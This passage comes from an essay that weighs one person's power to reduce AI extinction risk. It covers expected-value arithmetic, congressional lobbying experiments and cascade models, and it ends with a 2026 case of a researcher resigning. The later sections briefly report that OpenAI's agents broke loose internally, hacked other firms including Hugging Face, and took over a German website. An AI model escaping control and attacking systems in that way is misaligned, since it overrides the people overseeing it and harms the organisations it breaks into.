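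A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a more detailed calculation the same month, in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* The student used inputs meant to be cautious: a 0.75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a 5 per cent cut in that risk (relative to its current level) for each doubling of research, and a career of only 3.6 years before AI ends the need for it. The student still estimated that a new researcher would do as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

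At $4,000 a life, the total of $13.6 million is equivalent to 3,400 lives. But the student counted 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Dividing 3,400 by 90 billion gives about 0.04 microdooms, or roughly 300 lives among people alive today.

The calculation also contained a serious error. The student credited the 0.75 per cent figure to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose actual estimate in 2022 was 25 per cent, and could not say where the lower number came from. Correcting this makes the result about 33 times larger if everything else stays the same. The 5 per cent cut per doubling is no more reliable, since, as the student admits, nobody has measured it.

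These figures cannot show that research is a better use of time than campaigning. Suppose that each supporter in the invented campaign spends ten hours on it, and that a researcher works 2,000 hours a year. *Estimates of the expected utility gain* spreads the low figure over 20 years and the middle figure over five. On the low figure, an hour of the supporter's time does 160 times as much good as an hour of the researcher's. On the middle figure, the researcher's hour does 25 times as much good as the supporter's. Someone choosing between the two would do better to look for evidence about the particular job or campaign than to refine the arithmetic.

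### Sharing the credit

The estimates so far count a person's counterfactual effect. When several people depend on one another, their counterfactual effects may not add up to what they achieve together.

Suppose that Amina, Ben and Chloe want to hold a public meeting that would save six expected lives. The meeting needs Amina, who knows how to organise it, and at least one of the other two. All three turn up. Without Amina there would have been no meeting, so her counterfactual effect is six expected lives. Ben and Chloe each have a counterfactual effect of zero, because the meeting could have gone ahead with only one of them.

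The Shapley value divides the credit differently. For each order in which the three could have joined, it assigns the six lives to the person whose arrival makes the meeting possible.

| Order of joining | Who makes the meeting possible |
|---|---|
| Amina, Ben, Chloe | Ben |
| Amina, Chloe, Ben | Chloe |
| Ben, Amina, Chloe | Amina |
| Chloe, Amina, Ben | Amina |
| Ben, Chloe, Amina | Amina |
| Chloe, Ben, Amina | Amina |

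Amina makes the meeting possible in four of the six orders, so her share is four lives. Ben and Chloe get one life each.

Shapley values always add up to the total, which prevents double counting. If the meeting had needed all three people, each person's counterfactual effect would have been six lives, and the three effects would have added up to 18. The Shapley value would give each person two lives.

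The counterfactual effect is still the right measure for deciding what to do, as long as it allows for uncertainty about what other people will do. If Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Chloe will fail to turn up, his expected effect is 1.2 lives, not zero. The danger is that Ben and Chloe both stay at home because each is relying on the other.

Donors can make a similar mistake by supporting a charity only when its most important project would otherwise collapse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has advised a large fund on its grants, warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that this gives charities a reason to put their best work at risk and penalizes those that budget carefully.

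### Free riding

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described how a campaign can fail even when everyone agrees that it is worthwhile. A lower risk of extinction benefits people who did nothing as much as those who worked for it, so a selfish person will let others do the work. If enough people do the same, the work will not get done.

The invented campaign shows how weak the selfish motive is. Each supporter lowers the risk to her own life by 4 in 10 billion. Even if she values her life at $10 million, that is worth less than half a cent to her:

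$10,000,000 × 4/10,000,000,000 = $0.004

Even slight concern for other people changes the result. If she cares about each of eight billion strangers one-millionth as much as she cares about herself, together they count as much as 8,000 of her own lives, and her contribution is worth about $32. That figure rises in proportion to her concern.

The incentive to free ride explains why many people who could help do not, but it doesn't show that those who do help achieve nothing. Free riding also favours the AI companies. Olson thought that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member keeps a larger share of the benefit. A company with billions of dollars at stake has ample reason to pay for its own lobbyists, while a citizen's motive has to come from concern for others or from side benefits such as friendship.

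### Tiny chances and vast stakes

The formula has a weakness called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he keeps raising the reward. If your estimate of the chance that he is honest falls more slowly than the reward grows, expected value eventually favours handing over the wallet. Someone might say that AI campaigners do the same thing when they multiply a tiny chance by the whole human race.

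Taylor considers this objection and cites a video in which Robert Miles replies that it makes sense to use expected values when evidence supports them. The stranger's only evidence is his own promise, while supporters of a campaign can point to past laws and treaties, opinion polls, and the votes of particular legislators. They may still be wrong, but other people can check their reasons.

Another response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. In the invented campaign, each supporter has a 1 in 50 million chance of deciding whether there is a slowdown (2 per cent divided by a million). Under this rule, every one of them should stay at home, even though together they raise the chance of a slowdown by 2 percentage points. Almost no American should have voted in 2008 either. A more sensible version applies the limit to the chance that the whole group makes a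 difference. It would still rule out a lone inventor's plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world.

The stakes can distort an estimate as much as the chance can. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claims that, even on cautious assumptions, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point does at least as much good as rescuing 100 million people. The nurse's Saturday visits achieved the same reduction, one in a hundred million, which came to 80 lives. Bostrom's figure is more than a million times larger because he also counts future generations. Future people may well matter, but a person who multiplies by such a number can justify almost any sacrifice based on a guess. Counting only people alive today gives a lower answer that depends on fewer assumptions.

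Humility also calls for adjusting a figure that consists mostly of guesses. A supporter who calculates that she saves 3.2 lives should ask what similar efforts usually achieve, and move towards that figure in proportion to how weak her own evidence is. If she thinks that comparable campaigns save 0.1 lives per supporter, and gives her own calculation a tenth of the weight, her new estimate is about 0.4 lives:

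0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.41

The adjustment can also raise an estimate, for example when someone starts at zero because they believe "nothing I do matters."

An estimate can help a person choose between ways of helping, but even if it is high, how much of her life she owes to other people is a separate moral question. Taylor found the expected value of a career in AI safety to be enormous on most assumptions, but he wrote that probably nobody should make a reader feel guilty for choosing something else.

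## Writing to lawmakers and talking to other people

Most figures in an estimate of one person's effect are guesses. Contact with lawmakers is a partial exception, because political scientists have run experiments in which they randomly chose which lawmakers would hear from their constituents. The experiments are few and none of them concerned AI, but their results are a better starting point than a guess.

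### What happens to a message

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) is a study of how offices in the US Congress find out what voters want, based on interviews with 18 senior staff and a survey of 101. Staff enter each e-mail, letter and phone call into a database. Many offices check the sender's address and screen out people who live outside the district or state they represent. Staff can then label the message by topic and position.

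Before a vote or a speech, staff often search the database to see how many people have been in touch and what they want. The member may see only this tally, or hear about a few of the letters from an adviser. When Congress debated repealing President Obama's health care law in 2017, one office sorted its messages by whether the sender wanted to keep the law, thought the repeal bill did not go far enough, or supported the bill. Its staff estimated that most of the constituents who got in touch opposed the bill.

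Staff sort messages by topic, so a letter about human extinction that also complains about data centres could end up in a general "AI" pile. In his list for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin advises people who fear extinction to say so directly, so that nobody confuses their concern with broader ones, and to finish with one specific request.

A message to a lawmaker has little chance of changing a vote on which the parties are firmly divided. It can do more when views on a bill don't follow party lines, or when the lawmaker is deciding which bills to sponsor and which problems to spend time on. Views on AI still didn't follow party lines in 2026. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that year, every senator wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers, according to an observer quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

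On most issues, staff hear almost nothing from constituents. They then ask organised groups for their opinions, which favours people who are already organised. But staff also go to civic meetings and note the questions people ask. One chief of staff told the researchers that the few people who attend such meetings are not representative, but may matter more than "the other 719,000 people" in the district because their neighbours rely on them for political information.

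### Why effort counts

The same researchers asked congressional staff to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. They randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200) and whether the wording was similar or different. Staff rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to mention the letters to the member and how much weight they would give them.

Staff who read about 20 letters were 0.92 points more likely to mention them than staff who read about 2, and gave them 0.55 points more weight. Going from 20 letters to 200 had a smaller effect on the chance of a mention and no clear effect on the weight. A letter therefore probably adds more when almost nobody else has written than when it is part of a large campaign. Similar wording across letters lowered both ratings by nearly half a point.

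Lawmakers' staff distrust form letters because sending one takes so little effort. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who then said he had never written, apparently because he had forgotten signing a form e-mail.

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has asked staff directly how much influence different kinds of contact might have on a member who has not made up their mind. These are the answers of 194 staff in late 2010, from the Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011):

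| Contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence | "Some" influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| Personal letter | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Personal e-mail | 19% | 69% | 88% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% | 86% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% | 82% |
| Form e-mail | 1% | 50% | 51% |

80,000 Hours writes that over 90 per cent of congressional staff think a visit or a personal e-mail would help sway an undecided member. That fits results quoted in *The Facts*, a page by the American trade association NAIFA, which gives 94 per cent for visits and 92 per cent for personal e-mails. But most of the staff counted in such totals for e-mail chose "some" influence, and in 2010 only about one in five chose "a lot".

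These surveys also record what staff say, which may differ from what members do. An aide whose job is to serve voters has a reason to say that voters matter. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* also had a response rate of only 9.6 per cent, which it describes as similar to other surveys of congressional staff. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because an aide who wanted to flatter the public would have little reason to rate a personal letter so far above a form letter.

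The surveys also suggest that an ordinary person can stand out by describing local effects and personal experience. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91 per cent of staff said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9 per cent said they often received that information. For personal stories, 79 per cent said they would help and 18 per cent said they often received them. A nurse could describe what an AI-assisted pandemic would mean for her hospital better than most lobbyists could.

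Money still helps people get meetings with lawmakers' offices. Offices are more likely to agree to a meeting, and to send someone senior, when the constituents asking say they are campaign donors.

AI-written mail may weaken the signal that a personal letter sends. A thousand letters with the same wording are easy to recognise as a campaign, but an AI model can write a thousand different ones in minutes, each with its own story. If staff can no longer tell which writers made an effort, they may discount all written messages, including the sincere ones. 80,000 Hours expects calls and visits to stand out more as a result. That is a sensible prediction, but AI systems that can hold a phone conversation could weaken calls in the same way.

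### Experiments on real votes

In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole of Michigan State University used the campaign to test whether phone calls change legislators' votes. They randomly assigned each state legislator to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, found that being in one of the groups that received calls from constituents made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill. The callers had not planned to lobby anyone. A consulting firm phoned them at home, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would urge their legislator to vote for it. The firm then immediately connected those who agreed to the legislator's office.

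There was no detectable difference between the effect of 22 calls and that of 65. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough. He also warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on more divisive or more publicized issues.

The estimate rests on few people. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so a 12-point difference amounts to fewer than 20 votes.

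An earlier experiment, published by Bergan in 2009, tested e-mails to New Hampshire legislators. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online post reviewing the evidence on messaging campaigns, reports that legislators received about three e-mails each and became 20 percentage points more likely to vote as the senders wanted, though a footnote gives 12 points. Either figure is surprisingly large for three e-mails. The post notes that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

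Letters may work partly because lawmakers do not know what their voters think. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed the data, allowing for the possibility that legislators had passed the information to one another, and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice the original estimate. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, then reported that a coding error had made his published results wrong. The original finding does not depend on his analysis, but it comes from one session of one legislature. Congressional staff also seem to take little interest in polls, even when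 they have them.

### When lobbying fails

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. In one, a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed them on bills to help veterans. Those legislators were no more likely to sponsor the bills than legislators he had not briefed. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, sponsorship rose by about 4 percentage points.

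In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges and universities e-mailed legislators about education funding and asked for public support on Twitter, but that didn't work either.

These results are discouraging for anyone who plans to win over lawmakers with a technical briefing. They are weaker evidence about ordinary letters, because the lobbyists offered expertise and did not speak as constituents. Camp and colleagues mention another researcher's experiment that compared the two more directly. A call from an interest group's employee made no difference to legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. A worried person without expertise may therefore lose little by leaving the technical arguments to someone else and explaining why she, as a voter, is afraid.

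### How far the results apply to AI

A member of the US House represents roughly 720,000 people, about 240 times as many as a legislator in New Hampshire. If what matters is the share of constituents who write, three e-mails in New Hampshire correspond to about 720 in a House district:

3 ÷ 3,000 × 720,000 = 720

Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. A single letter is easily lost among them.

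AI also gets far more attention than a bullying bill, and has well-funded lobbies on both sides. Members of Congress in late 2026 were more likely to have an opinion on AI than legislators in 2011 were to have thought about bullying policies. Often no AI bill is awaiting a vote, so a letter can at most make the member pay more attention to the subject. The experiments therefore apply best to AI bills in state legislatures, where districts are smaller and many members still hear little about AI.

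*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. Its model takes the effects from the two Bergan experiments, estimates how often a small shift in votes would change the result, and scales up to Congress by population, with a further factor of two because Congress gets more attention. On this model, 19,000 messages have a 1 per cent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, or one changed outcome per 1.9 million messages. Another version of the paper gives 2.2 million messages for Congress and 17,000 for the Michigan legislature.

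The factor of two is a guess, and probably too small for an issue as prominent as AI. The model also spreads the effect evenly over the messages, although in Michigan the calls beyond the first 22 seemed to make no difference. Its figure for Congress could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

### What has happened with AI so far

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, runs the largest organised effort to bring constituents' worries about AI to lawmakers. Between November 2024 and 2026, it briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers and more than 125 British ones supported its campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former British minister for AI.

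ControlAI says that lawmakers signed partly because thousands of people had written to them. This is plausible, but the group's own staff were briefing lawmakers during the same period, and nobody has separated the two effects. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a ban. Britain has not passed the prohibition the campaign asks for, and its 125 supporters, spread across two houses, are far short of a majority in the 650-member House of Commons. Public endorsement from so many lawmakers is progress, but the campaign has not yet shown that they will act on the concern.

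Volunteers have had similar access on a much smaller scale. A maths teacher with no political connections or technical skills began contacting Australian politicians in early 2025. He has met several and believes he is changing some minds, though far too slowly. He also later helped found PauseAI Australia, part of an international campaign to pause the development of the most powerful AI. In Tasmania, an MP offered to meet another volunteer in response to a single letter.

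A third volunteer spent about six hours on a first e-mail and got a meeting with an MP's adviser, who said that AI policy was not the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer left demoralised. But if the adviser was right, the volunteer was the first constituent to raise AI, and the survey of congressional staff suggests that an extra voice counts most when no one else has spoken up. These are the volunteers' own accounts, and people who got no reply are less likely to write about their experience.

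Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, reportedly began to take the risk of extinction seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Mowshowitz thinks this prepared Casar and others to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Soares told a reporter that after that summer, a meeting he had arranged with one representative grew to about six members of Congress, who asked questions such as "How much time do we have?"

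Soares has a large audience and years of expertise, so these cases mostly support the view that well-placed people matter. They also show that lawmakers can change their minds about AI for the same reasons as anyone else, including reading a book that a constituent could recommend.

### Talking to friends and strangers

Conversation reaches people who never contact a lawmaker's office, but most attempts at political persuasion fail or wear off. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on how people vote in general elections.

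Some conversations change attitudes for months. In an experiment published in 2016, Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in South Florida to talk for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers encouraged voters to see things from another person's point of view, and the conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, conversations that used arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, the effect was small but lasted at least four months.

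None of these conversations was about AI, and fear of a new technology differs from prejudice. Still, the results support 80,000 Hours' advice to tell friends how one's own thinking has changed and how one feels about it.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke about the book for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

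The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one of them. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
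|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel they should give one. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the change may have faded.

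The newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. About an hour of discussion is a weak basis for becoming surer about a question on which specialists disagree. AI researchers' typical answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. The survey shows that one event can change what people say about the risk, but not that their new estimates are more accurate. Someone who talks to friends about AI should also tell them that specialists disagree.

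Technical experts can be new to AI safety. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, an engineer's friends can't assume that she has already heard the arguments.

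### From worry to action

A friend who becomes worried but does nothing hardly affects the risk. Making people more worried can also make them less willing to act. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes a study of climate e-mails sent to about 100,000 people. Adding a paragraph about the threat to recipients' food or health moved opinion towards the campaign's position, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 15 and 13 per cent respectively. The researchers thought the messages made people feel they needed to protect what they had.

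Personal appeals did better in other studies that Magee reviews. When street fundraisers mentioned a lake where they had played as children, 68 per cent of the people they spoke to gave money, compared with 49 per cent for a factual appeal. A health care group's standard e-mail persuaded 3.7 per cent of its members to sign a pledge, while an e-mail that quoted each member's earlier words persuaded 11 per cent.

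These tests measured small acts by people who mostly had some sympathy for the cause. They suggest that someone who wants a friend to write to a lawmaker should ask for only that and connect the request to something the friend has already said, without adding another frightening fact.

### What a day of this might achieve

Suppose an American spends a day writing to her representative and both senators. On a good day she also persuades four friends to do the same, which makes 15 messages instead of 3. The high estimate below uses the figure for Congress from *Writing Your Representatives*, and the low one assumes the true effect is a hundred times smaller. Both estimates use an invented value for the bill.

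| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 3 | 15 |
| Chance that one message changes the outcome | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Reduction in risk if the bill passes | 100 microdooms | 1,000 microdooms |
| Expected lives saved, among people alive today | 0.01 | 63 |

The high figure applies only if a strong bill is about to come to a vote, and both figures depend on the bill being helpful. If no vote is coming, the day's value comes from any attention the messages attract, which nobody has measured. The most likely visible result is that three offices each log a message and send a polite reply, and perhaps that a friend starts reading about the subject.

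The day may be better spent writing to a state legislator. On the same model, a message to Michigan's legislature is about 110 times as likely to change the outcome as a message to Congress, so writing about a state law would be equally worthwhile even if that law reduced the risk by only about 1 per cent as much as a federal one.

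## How one act can set off many others

A letter to a lawmaker is usually one message among many. Some acts have a larger effect because people who see them act too, and others then follow their example. In those cases, a person's effect depends largely on how close the people around her already are to acting.

### A hundred people in a square

To explain how one act can set off many others, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) supposes in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that each person has a threshold, the number of others they must see taking part before they join in. Thresholds vary because some people have more to gain or less to fear. A teacher with tenure may join a strike early, while a colleague whom the school could easily dismiss waits until many others are out.

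In his example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the riot ends with one rioter. The first person breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see two or more people riot first. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

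| People already rioting | People willing to riot, first crowd | People willing to riot, second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The riot grows as long as more people are willing to riot than are already doing so. Granovetter writes this as

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd that happens at one person, but if a second person had joined for any reason at all, the other 98 would have followed.

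More realistic crowds can be just as sensitive. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about six people if the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) is 12.2, but almost everyone joins if it is 12.3, a difference too small for any opinion poll to detect.

Credit is also hard to assign. If the person with threshold 50 in the first crowd had gone home, the riot would have stopped at 50 people, so that person's joining added 50 rioters. Each person in the chain was necessary for everything that came after them, though newspapers would credit whoever broke the window.

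Someone thinking of speaking out about AI doesn't know how many people others would need to see speak out before joining in. Hundreds may follow her, or no one may, because the next person needs to see two people do it first. Her effect could be very large, but she has almost no way to predict it.

### Opinions that people hide

Thresholds are hard to observe partly because people conceal what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would survive.

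Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. Each person weighs the social rewards of siding with the stronger party against the discomfort of claiming to believe something she doesn't. The more she privately dislikes the government, the fewer open opponents she needs to see before she stops pretending.

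A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can therefore prompt a few people to join it openly, and their example prompts others. Afterwards, people speak freely about grievances they had hidden, which makes the revolution look inevitable. Kuran made the same argument about Eastern Europe in 1989 in *Now out of Never*, first published in 1991.

In his model, Kuran assumes that people treat their own influence on the outcome as negligible and join a movement for the sake of their reputation and integrity. A movement can therefore succeed even if almost all its members believe, correctly, that their own participation does not decide the outcome.

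Americans readily tell pollsters that they distrust AI, so Kuran's theory does not fit the general public well. It may fit AI company employees, who have colleagues and careers to think about, and lawmakers who fear looking foolish if they talk about extinction.

Theories of this kind also leave out how people agree on what to do. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) explains that they treat protest as an assurance game, in which people will act if they are sure that enough others will. On that view, easy access to information solves the problem. But people who learn that a million others are worried about AI still have to decide which bill to support and who should negotiate it, and they need organisations to do that.

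### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

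People still working at Anthropic quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*).

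The first post had over 170 million views about a week later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon. The singer Sheryl Crow wrote about him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, urged supporters to drop everything and campaign.

Four days before the post, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, had described politicians as busy with other things, with the Senate away until 14 September. Within three days of it, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats, but the responses came from both parties:

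- Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on a television talk show that AI posed a "catastrophic risk".
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress.
- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the post to promote his bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

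House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had only four more working days scheduled before the November elections, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. A senior Democrat who asked not to be named told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

Voters noticed too. Soon afterwards, the pollster David Shor reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In the same polling, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI's salience had risen from a low base, and AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

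### What had changed by December

Three months later, Congress had still not passed safety rules for frontier AI or agreed on what they should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors.

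But Congress had started to prepare. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes. Some incoming committee chairs had also resisted a proposed select committee on AI because they didn't want to lose control of the subject.

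The clearest legal changes came from voters, who in November passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures limit the industry, but people had been campaigning against data centres long before Coxon resigned, often for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Anthropic, the company he had left, showed signs of changing its conduct. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also proposed a law that could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

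Six weeks is a short delay, and the company that delayed was already the most willing to talk about slowing down. Still, it is a real setback for a business racing its competitors, and few campaigns about AI can show as large a result.

### How much of this was Coxon's doing

Some of what followed would have happened anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence by 4 September, before Coxon posted anything. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace within five days of the resignation, and said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he attributed his increased worry to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay more than the decision to publish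 it.

The summer's incidents had also prepared the public for Coxon's warning. AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website and used it as a message board. Coxon's warning came four days later.

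Earlier warnings are a rough test of how much this mattered. In 2024 William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions on its own. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "the world is in peril". Both had positions and expertise like Coxon's, but their warnings had far less effect than his.

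The comparison suggests that timing matters a great deal, but it can't separate timing from the other differences between the two cases. Sharma wrote about several dangers besides AI, while Coxon made one blunt accusation. Coxon's former colleagues also confirmed what he said almost at once. In Granovetter's terms, Hubinger and Marks had low thresholds, and their replies may have mattered as much as the original post. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* suggests other explanations, including AI's recent solution of a famous mathematical problem, but leaves open which is right.

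Hidden opinions can explain only part of it. Surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers saw a serious chance of extinction, as Noahpinion points out, so the belief was never really a secret. The difference was that employees of a leading company said it in public, under their own names, when millions of people were paying attention.

The case is weak evidence against the claim that one person is powerless, because Coxon was an insider. People listened to him because he had worked at two frontier AI companies, though he was not famous or senior. A nurse who posted the same seven messages would have had no inside knowledge to offer. Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Readers may have given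 his resignation more weight for that reason, as congressional staff do with letters that took effort.

He may also have had professional help. The conservative website RedState repeats a claim by the publication Pirate Wires that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence was working with him as the post spread. Pirate Wires cites two unnamed people and an e-mail of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. DEY. also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

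The Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and Coxon answered "Not at all". Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, but acknowledged asking about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

The e-mail is dated the day after the post, so it cannot show that the firm helped to plan the post. The more important claim is that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, the firm knew about the announcement beforehand, and Coxon's success was partly due to an organised movement as well as his own courage, though his warning would be no less accurate.

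### The attempts nobody remembers

People who want to show that one person can make a difference tend to choose examples like Coxon. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging how well something works by looking only at the cases that succeeded. A fair estimate has to include the people who took the same kind of risk and changed nothing.

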